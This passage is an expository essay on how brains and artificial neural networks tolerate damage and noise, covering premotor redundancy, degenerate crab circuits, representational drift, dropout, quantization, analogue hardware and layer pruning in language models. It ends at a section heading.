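Researchers have worked out how one part of the mouse brain survives a large disturbance. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied the premotor cortex, which holds a plan for a movement until it is time to act. In the experiment, a mouse feels a pole with its whiskers, waits for a second or two and then licks to the left or right, depending on where the pole was. During the wait, some premotor neurons fire more when the mouse is going to lick left, and others when it is going to lick right.

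Li and colleagues used light to silence this area on one side of the brain during the wait. When they stopped, the activity quickly returned to the pattern for the movement the mouse had been planning. After they silenced both sides, the plan did not return. In some mice, they also cut the corpus callosum, which links the two sides. Each side could still hold a plan by itself, but a silenced side no longer recovered, as Yirka (2016) reports in *Mouse study shows how fault tolerance works in the brain*. In mice with the link intact, the restored plan must therefore have come from the other side.

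In a follow-up, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) measured how complete the recovery was. At the end of the wait, the difference in firing between left and right plans averaged 2.87 spikes per second normally and 2.24 after silencing on one side. The mice licked in the correct direction on 83.9 per cent of normal trials and 77.3 per cent of trials with silencing. Both the difference in firing and the mice's advantage over guessing fell by about a fifth.

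A second copy of the plan did not guarantee recovery. Both sides carried the plan in all these mice, but in some, silencing the left side also erased the plan on the right, and neither side recovered. These mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left side. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the left side depended on the right instead.

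Recovery requires two things that conflict. The intact side must not pick up the fault, yet the damaged side must receive the plan. Chen and colleagues described each side's activity with a simple rule:

next signal = a × own signal + b × other side's signal

Suppose both sides start with a signal of 1, and light holds the left at 0 for five steps. If each side always moves to the average of the two signals, the right falls by half at every step, to 0.03, so the left has almost nothing to copy when the light goes off. If b is always zero, the right keeps its signal but the left stays at 0. The solution is to make b depend on each side's own signal, so that b is zero when the signal is strong and a weak side moves to the average. The right then stays at 1, and the left climbs to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88 in the three steps after the light goes off.

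The recordings fitted a rule of this kind, with a smaller b when a side's own signal was strong. Chen and colleagues then tested the rule by silencing one side late in the wait. The other side lost more of its plan on trials where its own signal had been weak before the silencing. Artificial networks they trained on the task became similarly robust only under certain conditions, including being divided into loosely connected halves.

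Premotor cortex therefore keeps working after thousands of its neurons are silenced because of a particular circuit. This robustness requires two separate copies of the plan, a connection between them, and a way to change that connection's influence at the right moment. The experiments show precision in how the two groups of neurons holding these copies connect, but because they silenced thousands of neurons together, they don't show whether any individual neuron matters.

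A backup may also come from sources besides the other side of the brain. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, researchers disturbed the same premotor area through the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The premotor activity recovered afterwards, even when they disturbed the cerebellum on both sides. They suggest that other regions kept track of the situation and supplied the missing information.

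### How few neurons an animal can notice

Experimenters can also add activity to see how little of it an animal can detect. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond when a weak electric current stimulated the part of the cortex that serves the whiskers. They then made one neuron at a time fire a short train of about 14 spikes. On average, this caused a response in 5 per cent of trials.

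An effect of this size is hard to establish for any one cell. If a rat responded on 20 per cent of trials without stimulation and 25 per cent with it, an experimenter would need about 1,100 trials of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Houweling and Brecht base their case on the average across many cells, and the effect varied greatly between them. Apparently excitatory cells had weak effects, while apparently inhibitory cells had stronger and more variable ones.

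The effect also depends on where the neuron is. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, concluded that the animal gives disproportionate weight to inhibitory neurons and to deep cells that respond strongly to whisker touches. When Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the thalamus, which relays whisker signals to the cortex, rats responded no more often than without stimulation. This was surprising because the relay has relatively few cells, so each might be expected to matter more.

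Single neurons can also influence movement. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* (Brecht, 2009) describes experiments in which a few spikes from one motor cortex cell caused a long series of small movements in several whiskers. The spike rate affected the size and direction of the movements, while the number of spikes mainly affected the delay. But in the brainstem cells that drive the whisker muscles, each spike produced a brief twitch after a fixed delay.

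These results are less surprising if London and colleagues were right that one extra spike leads to about 28 more. A train of 14 spikes would then add almost 400 in the neurons that receive it.

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, estimated how many cells must be active for a mouse to reliably notice the activity. They trained mice to lick when light activated a broad patch of whisker cortex. They then aimed a laser at chosen groups of 5 to 200 excitatory cells near the cortical surface and counted the cells that responded. The detection rate rose steeply with the number of active cells.

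| Cells activated | Detection, as a share of the rise from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| 14 | 10% |
| 22 | 50% |
| 37 | 90% |

Around the middle of this range, each additional neuron raised the chance of a lick by about 5 percentage points. Activating the chosen cells also suppressed many of their neighbours, but the mice's responses depended mainly on how many of the chosen cells were active. Daniel Huber and colleagues had earlier found a threshold of about 60 cells, using less precisely aimed light. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that single cells had more effect in the rat studies partly because many of them were in a deeper layer, which sends the cortex's output elsewhere.

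Such sensitivity does not necessarily favour the precise picture, because which cells were active hardly mattered. The mice detected different groups of neurons in different sessions. In another test, detection improved by 12 percentage points between sessions when the laser targeted the same cells both times and by 9 points when it targeted different ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For this task, excitatory cells near the surface seem nearly interchangeable, although the rat studies suggest that they could not replace deep cells or inhibitory ones.

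An animal can notice when a few of its neurons are stimulated and still be unaffected if those neurons die. Suppose 10,000 neurons each fire randomly and independently, once per second on average. In half a second they will produce about 5,000 spikes, with a standard deviation of 71. If a laser makes 14 of them fire ten extra spikes each, as in Dalgleish and colleagues' experiment, the total rises by 140, about twice the standard deviation. If the same 14 neurons die, the total falls by only 7 on average. The brain could therefore detect the stimulation by simply counting spikes, and still tolerate the loss of those neurons.

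### Different settings, the same rhythm

A circuit of only a few cells cannot rely on pooling. In crabs and lobsters, a group of about 30 neurons controls the stomach. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire in a repeating sequence to move food through a filter. The sequence looks much the same in every animal, and for many years physiologists assumed that the strengths of the synapses and of the currents in each cell had to be much the same too.

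Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested this on a computer in 2004. Their model had one cell of each kind and seven synapses. They chose five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third, with different mixtures of electrical currents. Four of the synapses could take five strengths each and the other three could take six. That makes

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

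circuits, and they simulated all of them. About a fifth fired in the right order. Roughly 450,000, or a little over 2 per cent, also matched lobsters' rhythms on every measure that the researchers checked, such as the speed of the rhythm and the length of each burst. Some of these successful circuits had very different synapses and currents.

Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different structures or settings produce the same function. It differs from redundancy because these circuits have no spare parts. The settings still matter, since almost 98 per cent of the combinations failed to match a lobster's neural activity. A change to one synapse may be harmless only if another synapse or current changes to compensate.

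For the same reason, a circuit with average settings can fail even if every animal in the average has a working circuit. Suppose a rhythm is normal when the product of two currents is between 12 and 20. One crab has currents of 2 and 8 and another has 8 and 2, so both have a product of 16. A model with their average currents, 5 and 5, would have a product of 25 and would not work. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues found this problem in 2002 when they tried to build a model neuron from averaged measurements.

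In *GPC-based robustness analysis of neural systems through probabilistic recurrence metrics*, Sutulovic, Katz and colleagues (2026) point out a related problem with averaging the output. If many neurons fire in bursts but at different times, their average activity may look almost steady even though no single cell's activity is. They propose a method for finding how much a model's settings can vary before its average activity changes qualitatively. In their view, this is often the more relevant question for a living brain, which needs enough cells to work properly but can tolerate some that do not.

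Living crabs vary too. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder measured currents in the same identified neuron in different crabs and found that they differed two- to fourfold. These circuits do depend on particular cells with particular connections, as the precise picture holds, but an engineer who copied every value from one animal would copy many details that another animal does without.

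### Neurons that change what they represent

The settings that support a function can also change within one animal. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed neurons in the hippocampus of mice over 45 days as the animals ran along a familiar track. Many were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. On any two days, only 15 to 25 per cent of the active cells were the same. Those cells kept their preferred places, and there were enough of them for the researchers to work out where a mouse was.

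Researchers call changes in neurons' responses over time representational drift. Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported it in 2017 in the parietal cortex of mice that kept performing a familiar navigation task well. In 2021 Carl Schoonover and colleagues found that neurons in the smell cortex changed their responses so much over a month that a decoder trained on the first day did little better than chance on the last. The drift was slower for odors the mice smelled every day.

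A fixed circuit could not easily use signals that keep moving between cells, so drift is a problem for the strongest form of the precise-circuit view. But Sadra Sadeh and Claudia Clopath argued in 2022 that differences in behaviour between sessions could explain part of the apparent drift in the visual cortex. Kristopher Jensen and colleagues recorded from movement areas in rats for weeks and found that single neurons were stable once the analysis allowed for small changes in the rats' movements. Neurons in the songbird's HVC, the clock described earlier, also keep firing at the same points in the song for weeks.

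Another possibility is that a population's overall pattern persists while individual cells change. In 2020 Juan Gallego and colleagues found patterns in monkeys' motor areas that stayed similar for up to two years, although their electrodes picked up different neurons over time. The similarity appeared only after they realigned the recordings mathematically, and the rest of the brain would need some equivalent of that step.

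Downstream circuits could cope with neurons that change roles by gradually adjusting their connection weights. If 3 per cent of neurons change roles each day, only 40 per cent will still have their original roles after 30 days. A downstream circuit with fixed weights would then decode most of the cells incorrectly, but if it corrected its weights daily, no more than 3 per cent of them would ever be out of date. Michael Rule and colleagues analysed Driscoll's recordings in 2020 and found that small, continual changes in weights would be enough to keep the information readable.

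On that account, the brain passes the exchange test only because the exchanges happen slowly enough for the reader to learn. If an experimenter swapped the roles of thousands of neurons overnight, the same animal might get lost on a track it had known for weeks.

### Robustness to one disturbance but not another

An animal that survives one disturbance may not survive another, and animals that look equally healthy can have different weaknesses. In the example of the two crabs, a drug that removes one unit of the first current lowers the first animal's product to 8, which stops its rhythm, but lowers the second animal's product to 14, which is still normal.

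Experiments on real crabs show the same kind of hidden difference. Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the stomach circuit from 7 to 23 degrees Celsius and found that the rhythm sped up about fourfold while its neurons kept their order and relative timing. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down in ways that differed from crab to crab and could not be predicted from their normal rhythms.

The size of a disturbance is also a poor guide to its effects. Li and colleagues' mice usually licked in the correct direction even after losing all the activity in an important area on one side of the brain. But a second copy of a plan gives no protection against a small change that affects both copies. In slices of rat cortex, Yael Chagnac-Amitai and Barry Connors found in 1989 that blocking only 10 to 20 per cent of inhibition allowed bursts of synchronised activity to spread through the tissue, much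 as they do in a seizure.

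## Designing artificial neural networks on each picture

People who build artificial neural networks have often argued that brains tolerate damage because they pool many similar, noisy units, and that machines should do the same.

Pooling and noise have different effects, but this argument treats them as inseparable. A pool survives the loss of some units because it has others to spare, and it would survive just as well without noise, which only makes it less accurate.

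The argument therefore also needs the premise that noise causes the brain's robustness, rather than just being something the brain tolerates. Noise could do this indirectly. A network that learns while its units keep failing has to spread its work over many of them, and it may keep that arrangement when the failures stop. Engineers can test this by adding noise only during training and then checking whether the finished network is more robust.

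### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an artificial neural network based on the statistical picture. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he objected that exact logic, which McCulloch and Pitts had used, did not suit a system whose precise wiring nobody knew. He used probability theory instead, and assumed that the most important networks in a brain are largely random at birth and differ between individuals.

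His Mark I Perceptron had 400 light sensors with random connections to 512 "association" units, each of which switched on when its total input passed a threshold. Adjustable weights linked these units to eight outputs, and only those weights changed with learning. In the rule that became standard, each weight changes after every example by

change in weight = (correct output − actual output) × activity of the association unit

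If an output is 0 when it should be 1, the weights from all the active units rise by 1, so the same image is more likely to switch that output on next time. Every response drew on many association units, so Rosenblatt expected that removing some of them would slightly weaken everything the machine had learned, without erasing any one response.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons have severe limits. For example, a perceptron cannot tell whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even unless at least one association unit receives input from every sensor. A perceptron whose random wiring lacked the right association units could not learn to make them. The remedy was to train the earlier layers too. This became practical after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that calculates how a small change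 to each weight would alter the error. Most networks still start with random weights, as Rosenblatt's theory would suggest, but training then changes every layer.

### What became of graceful degradation

Rumelhart and Hinton were connectionists, researchers who explained thought by the joint activity of many simple units. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), they listed graceful degradation as an advantage of networks over conventional programs, which may crash because of one wrong instruction.

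The idea had the most success in psychology. In 1991 Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a network that had learned to link written words to meanings. It began to mistake words for others with related meanings, much like patients with deep dyslexia, who may read "peach" as "apricot".

Engineers found that networks do not automatically tolerate damage. Ordinary training reduces errors while all the units are working, so it does not prevent a network from depending heavily on one of them. In 1990 Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay made networks more tolerant by disabling units at random during training.

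### How dropout works

A similar procedure became famous two decades later for a different reason. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, used it to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. They attributed this to units that had become useful only in combination with several other specific units.

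Their method, dropout, makes such combinations unreliable. For each training example, a program chooses anew which hidden units (those between the input and the output) to silence, each with a probability of one half. The remaining units produce an answer, and the program adjusts their weights to reduce the error. After training, all the units stay on. Since twice as many are now active, the program halves their outgoing weights to keep the total signal the same.

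Common software libraries rescale during training instead, as Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, explain. If a unit's output is y and the program keeps it with probability p, then

signal sent = y / p with probability p, and 0 otherwise

The average signal is y, so the finished network needs no correction.

A small example shows why this discourages reliance on any one unit. Suppose an output should be 1, and ten units each send a signal of 1. The network could give one unit a weight of 1 and ignore the rest, or give all ten a weight of 0.1. With every unit present, both arrangements output 1. With dropout at one half, the first outputs either 0 or 2, so its squared error is always 1. The second's output varies around 1, with an average squared error of 0.1. Training reduces the average error, so it favours the arrangement that spreads the weight.

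Dropout improved accuracy on new examples. The best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 with dropout, and to about 110 when they also dropped a fifth of the input pixels. On photographs from 1,000 categories, dropout in one layer lowered the error rate from 48.6 to 42.4 per cent.

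Keeping many copies of each unit could also protect a network against dropout. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) call this a poor solution, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. They expected units in the same layer to keep learning different things. A network trained with dropout should therefore look more like Cowan and Winograd's networks, in which many different units share each function, than like von Neumann's bundles of identical wires.

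### Dropout in large models

The usual dropout rate has fallen from 50 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in language models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the makers of later models such as LLaMA do not report using dropout at all (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*). A large language model usually sees each piece of text only once in training, so it has little chance to overfit. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters this way, and those without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering.

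One of the two fact-editing methods they tried also worked better on models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change all of them. That would be the kind of redundancy expected from the design argument, but the other editing method showed no significant difference.

Noise is still useful when data are scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same text and added a task in which the models predicted the next word from input with random parts hidden. They estimate that the added task was as helpful as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

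Elhoushi and colleagues also used dropout to skip whole layers. In the models they studied, each layer adds a correction to a running signal, so the signal can pass unchanged past a skipped layer. At first, skipping layers 10 per cent of the time raised the prediction error of a 271-million-parameter model by 3.2 per cent. After more than 2,400 training runs, they recommend skipping later layers more often than early ones, and skipping less as training goes on. With good settings, models reached a similar or lower error with up to 25 per cent less computation.

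The finished models also got worse only gradually when Elhoushi and colleagues left out layers to save time, and models trained with a higher average skipping rate tended to tolerate this better. Random failures during training can therefore make a model robust even after the failures stop. But the models were trained and tested with the same kind of loss, so the result does not establish that noise protects against other disturbances.

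### Feedback that helps only with dropout

Brains have many connections from later visual areas back to earlier ones, but most artificial vision systems do not. In *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) tested whether such feedback makes vision more robust, and whether its effect depends on noise. *Patterns* published the study in October 2026. According to the idw press release *Brain research* (2026), Greco had expected feedback alone to improve robustness.

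The networks had three layers and learned to sort 50,000 small colour photographs into ten categories. Each network processed an image for ten steps and gave an answer at every step. Half the networks had connections from the top layer back to the bottom one. The researchers gave the other half more units so that both designs had about 1.6 million adjustable parameters. They trained each design with and without 50 per cent dropout, and repeated each of the four combinations ten times from different starting weights.

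All four kinds of network classified about 70 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and those without feedback did slightly better. Greco and colleagues then added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, to between 5 and 95 per cent of the pixels in the images. They also made adversarial changes, which altered every pixel by 0.01 to 0.05 in the direction most likely to cause a mistake.

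Without dropout, feedback made the networks less accurate on noisy images, though it helped somewhat against the stronger adversarial changes. With dropout, feedback improved accuracy on noisy images, and the networks with both were the most robust of the four types against noise and adversarial changes. When the networks could stop as soon as they were confident enough, those with feedback and dropout answered about twice as fast as the plain networks but lost about 10 per cent in accuracy.

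*Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) describes further tests from the published version. On a harder task with 100 categories and 95 per cent of the pixels corrupted, networks trained without dropout performed close to chance, while those with feedback and dropout improved from step to step. Some of that improvement may come from averaging, since each step showed the same image with fresh noise.

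Two of the controls weaken the comparison with brains. Leaving dropout on during the test made every network less accurate, but a brain cannot switch its noise off after learning. When the researchers replaced dropout with bell-curve noise in the units' activity, the networks were less robust and feedback gave no advantage, so the benefit came specifically from silencing units at random.

Dropout also differs from synaptic failure, the best-known source of noise in brains. Dropout silences a unit's signal to all its targets at once. But if a neuron with 1,000 synapses fires and each synapse independently fails half the time, about 500 still transmit the spike.

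Feedback may also need a more specific job. Greco and colleagues had let training determine what the feedback did. *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* describes a network that used feedback to predict activity in earlier layers as it looked for places to grasp an object. Its accuracy improved over 15 steps at every level of image noise, with a small loss on clean images.

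### Noise with the right correlations

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether noise works better if units share it, as neurons in the cortex do. They trained a network to recognise pictures of clothing, then showed it clean and altered versions of the same pictures and measured how one layer's activity changed. They added noise with the same correlations as these changes to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. For comparison, they used equally strong noise that was independent in each unit. The table shows the share of altered pictures that the networks classified correctly.

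| Noise in the layer | Strong adversarial changes | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% |
| Independent | 24% | 29% |
| Correlated | 55% | 64% |

In the visual cortex, shared noise does the most harm when it resembles a change in the stimulus. Preble and colleagues based their noise on changes that the network should ignore, so the later layers learned to ignore them. The method requires knowing roughly which changes to expect. Noise based on one kind of adversarial change also helped against others, but noise based on one natural change, such as blur, usually did little against a different one. Stronger noise made the network less accurate on clean pictures.

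Randomness can make a network look safer than it is by disrupting attacks that calculate how each pixel affects the answer. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated several random defences by averaging that calculation over many runs. In Preble and colleagues' tests, correlated noise had a much smaller advantage against an attack that does not use this calculation. The motion blur result does not have this problem, because nobody chooses the blur to fool the network.

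### Low-precision arithmetic

Even if noise does not make a network more robust, a designer might accept it to save energy, as brains seem to do at their synapses. The most common way to save energy is to store each weight with fewer digits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits. Arithmetic on shorter numbers also uses less energy. In 2014 Mark Horowitz estimated that multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes about a fifteenth of the energy of multiplying two 32-bit ones.

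In exchange, the designer accepts a small error in every weight. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when a unit adds up its inputs. But the errors are imprecision, not noise, because a digital chip makes the same rounding errors every time and any number of chips can run identical copies of the network.

Rounding at random can help when a chip stores numbers with low precision. Suppose each training step calls for raising a weight by a tenth of the smallest increment the chip can store. Ordinary rounding turns each change into zero, so the weight never moves. If the chip instead rounds up at random one time in ten, the weight rises at the right average rate. In 2015 Suyog Gupta and colleagues used this method to train networks with 16-bit numbers almost as accurately as with 32-bit ones.

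*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports a related effect in networks that keep only the sign of each weight. Adding moderate noise to the weights before discarding their sizes could make these networks more accurate, while too much noise reduced them to guessing. A likely reason is that noise often flips the sign of a small weight but rarely that of a large one, so the small weights mostly cancel out. The noise would then preserve some of the information about size that rounding otherwise destroys, much as it lifts a weak signal over a threshold.

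Random rounding of the input can also reduce the effect of adversarial changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, round each pixel up or down at random to a multiple of 1/N, with probabilities that make the average equal the pixel's original value. If N is 4, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.75 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise. A smaller N means more noise, and when N is 1 every pixel becomes a random sequence of 0s and 1s. In a network that had also trained on adversarial images, the method raised average accuracy under attack from 15.7 to 25.3 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.8 to 88.5 per cent. Without that training, accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to 9.8 per cent, and accuracy on clean images fell by 3.5 percentage points.

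### Analogue and neuromorphic chips

Analogue chips let physics do the arithmetic. A designer stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it, and applies the inputs as voltages. Each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet:

total current = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + … + V_N G_N

This is the weighted sum that a unit of a neural network needs. The chip computes it without moving the weights from a separate memory, a step that uses much of the energy in an ordinary computer. In 2023 researchers at IBM ran a speech recognition network with 45 million weights on five such chips, and it was nearly as accurate as the software version.

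However, conductances vary between devices and drift over time. Averaging several devices reduces random errors, but halving the error takes four times as many devices. Four more bits of precision would take 256 times as many, while doubling a digital multiplier from 4 to 8 bits takes only about four times the circuitry. Designers therefore try to make the network tolerate the errors. Vinay Joshi and colleagues reported in 2020 that adding noise to the weights during training preserved most of a network's accuracy when they moved it to analogue memory. This agrees with the results on dropout, since the network was trained with the same kind of error that would later occur on the chip.

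Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons more closely by communicating with spikes, but they are not necessarily noisy. Intel's Loihi, from 2018, simulates about 130,000 neurons with digital circuits, so it produces the same spikes for the same input unless a programmer adds randomness. Such chips save energy because a circuit does little until a spike arrives, but they save less when most neurons are active. They are also somewhat harder to train. A small change in a weight often doesn't change whether a neuron fires, so backpropagation needs an approximation to determine which way to adjust the weight.

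### Mortal computation

Hinton went further in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) and proposed giving up the requirement that digital chips behave identically. That requirement lets the same program run on every chip, but meeting it takes a great deal of energy and money. Manufacturers could instead grow cheap, imprecise hardware, and each device would learn to use its own peculiarities. He called this "mortal computation" because what a device has learned is lost when the device fails.

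Suppose a faulty connection in one device doubles every signal it carries. The device compensates by learning a weight of 0.5 there instead of 1. If somebody copies that weight to a device without the fault, the signal will be half as strong as it should be. So mortal computers can tolerate unreliable manufacture, in line with the statistical picture, but they would fail an exchange test between devices because each set of weights fits only the hardware that learned it.

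Backpropagation is also hard to use on such hardware because it requires an accurate description of what every unit computes. Hinton suggested a method in which each layer learns to be more active for real data and less active for false data, using only signals that travel forwards. On several small test problems, this method was slower than backpropagation and did not do quite as well on new examples.

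Digital models can also share what they learn. If 1,000 identical copies each train on different data, they can average the changes to their weights, and every copy benefits from all the training. To save energy, Hinton's mortal computers give up the precision that exact copying requires, so they cannot combine their weights. One would have to learn from another's answers, as a student learns from a teacher, which conveys far less at a time. In 2023 Hinton said that digital models' ability to share had led him to think digital intelligence might be better than the biological kind.

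### Building in specific structure

The owl's delay lines and the fly's motion detectors suggest instead that a designer should work out which connections a task needs and build them in. The most successful example is the convolutional network. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version, the neocognitron of 1980, on cells in the visual cortex. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions use the same weights.

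If every pixel of a 32-by-32-pixel image connects to every unit of a layer the same size, training has to set 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer with three-by-three patches needs only nine weights for each feature it detects, because it reuses them across the image. The network therefore does not have to learn to detect edges separately in each corner. Like the wiring rules in a genome, these few weights specify a large number of exact connections.

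Copying more of the brain's wiring has had smaller benefits. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* describes networks that combined sight and sound and had feedback connections modelled on the human brain's. They developed a lasting preference for visual information, as people do, but the gains in learning and robustness were modest. John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, reports that even networks with no feedback learned to join fragments of an outline into a shape, a task many researchers had linked to feedback in the brain. The networks did best after training on gentle curves, which people also find easiest to see.

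Large amounts of training data can make up for a lack of built-in structure. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, the design behind most large language models. The transformer had to learn nearly everything about which patches belong together from training. With about 1.3 million training images, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but with 300 million it did better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had argued in 2019 that this pattern runs through the history of artificial intelligence. In his account, building in knowledge about a problem helps for a while, but general methods with more computing power then do better.

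The success of such networks supports one part of the statistical picture, because their designers start with many similar units and random weights. It provides little evidence for the role of noise, since the chips that run them are digital and the largest models mostly train without dropout. Transformers also rely on design, as people chose how their layers pass information along, and even Dosovitskiy's version divided each image into patches in advance.

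Built-in structure may still matter where data are limited. Alex Warstadt and colleagues estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion word fragments, more than 100,000 times as much. Evolution may have supplied some of the structure that lets a child learn from so little. But children also learn by looking, touching and talking to people, so we can't tell from word counts alone how much of the difference comes from built-in structure.

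## Whether trained artificial networks are statistical or circuit-dependent

Training could turn a large language model's similar units and random starting weights into circuits that depend on particular connections. Researchers can test this because they can change any weight, rerun the same input and then restore the original weight. Most artificial networks have no spike times, so the jitter test does not apply to them, but the deletion, exchange and rewiring tests do. Rounding the weights also tests how precise each connection has to be. Outside researchers can alter only models whose weights are public, so most of the evidence comes from models smaller than the leading ones.

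### Rounding the weights

A weight stored with b bits can take 2ᵇ values, so 4 bits allow 16 values and 2 bits allow only four. Suppose the values are evenly spaced and cover three standard deviations on either side of zero. The typical rounding error, as a fraction of a typical weight, is then

√3 / (2ᵇ − 1)

The error in the weights is about 3 per cent at 6 bits, 12 per cent at 4 bits and 58 per cent at 2 bits. If 1,000 inputs all push a unit equally in the same direction, independent errors of 12 per cent in their weights change the total by about 0.4 per cent. If the inputs nearly cancel, the same errors could reverse the sign of the total.

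*Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested two small language models on multiple-choice questions. Rounding to 6 bits did no measurable harm. Rounding to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 14.3 points in one with 0.6 billion. Averaging the smaller model's answers over four different orders of the options halved its drop in accuracy, to about 7 points. Some errors caused by rounding therefore depended on the order of the options and partly cancelled in the average, as independent noise does in a pool of neurons.

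*On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives average percentage scores for a family of small models on eight tests.

| Parameters | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 47.5 | 43.5 | 40.1 |
| 350 million | 54.4 | 49.5 | 42.5 |
| 600 million | 57.9 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
| 1 billion | 61.2 | 55.5 | 41.6 |

Guessing would score about 35 per cent. At 2 bits, the largest model has lost almost all the benefit of being eight times the size of the smallest.

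Better rounding methods make the errors compensate for one another. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, found that a model with 70 billion parameters still worked at 2 bits with two such methods. The method can matter more than the number of bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the accuracy of another 70-billion-parameter model fell from 95.3 to 92.1 per cent with one method at 4 bits, but to 65.1 per cent with a different method at 8 bits.

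Standard measures can also miss damage to a network. *Linger and Lose* (2026) reports that models trained with only three possible values for each weight can score nearly as well as usual on these measures, even though their capacity to store facts falls by more than half.

Most of these networks therefore need far less precision than a computer can provide. But rounding to 4 bits preserves which connections are strong and which are negative, so a network that still works after rounding may depend on its pattern of connections.

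### Removing and reordering layers

Language models can also lose much larger parts. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped adjacent layers without retraining, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy at predicting text. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that the first and last layers are exceptions.

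This tolerance comes partly from the running signal that bypasses each layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier experiments on image networks. Only the networks with a path around each layer still worked after losing a layer, and they did so even if they had never been trained with layers missing. A network's performance can therefore decline gradually under damage even if it was not trained to handle noise.

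Two layers can do different jobs even if a network still works after they are swapped. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared swapping two layers with overwriting one layer with a copy of the other. He measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. In GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019, overwriting a layer with its neighbour gave a value below 0.1 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs. In the newer and larger Qwen3-8B, the average was 1.1. Swapping never changed the predictions more than overwriting did in any model he tested, and the gap between the two grew as models trained. This suggests that many neighbouring layers in the newer model do different jobs, even though their order matters less.

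Arithmetic is much more fragile than other abilities. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained it on answers written by the intact model. The pruned model kept about 90 per cent of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks such as writing code. On mathematical word problems, the intact model scored 79.3 per cent. A version with layers removed scored 0.9 per cent, and retraining it on similar problems raised its score to only 51.5 per cent.

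Removing certain layers near the middle of a language model, in some cases just one, often made it fail at sums like (7 + 5) − 6 but hardly affected its summaries of news articles. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found a similar difference when the middle layers all worked on the same input at once, instead of each using the previous one's result. Scores declined gradually on every test except mathematical word problems, which need several steps in sequence.

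The choice of test affects how robust a model seems. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that models with parts removed can often still pick the right answer from a list even when they can no longer produce it. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss serious damage, and so could Jonas and Kording's test on a game's first frame.

### One weight in billions

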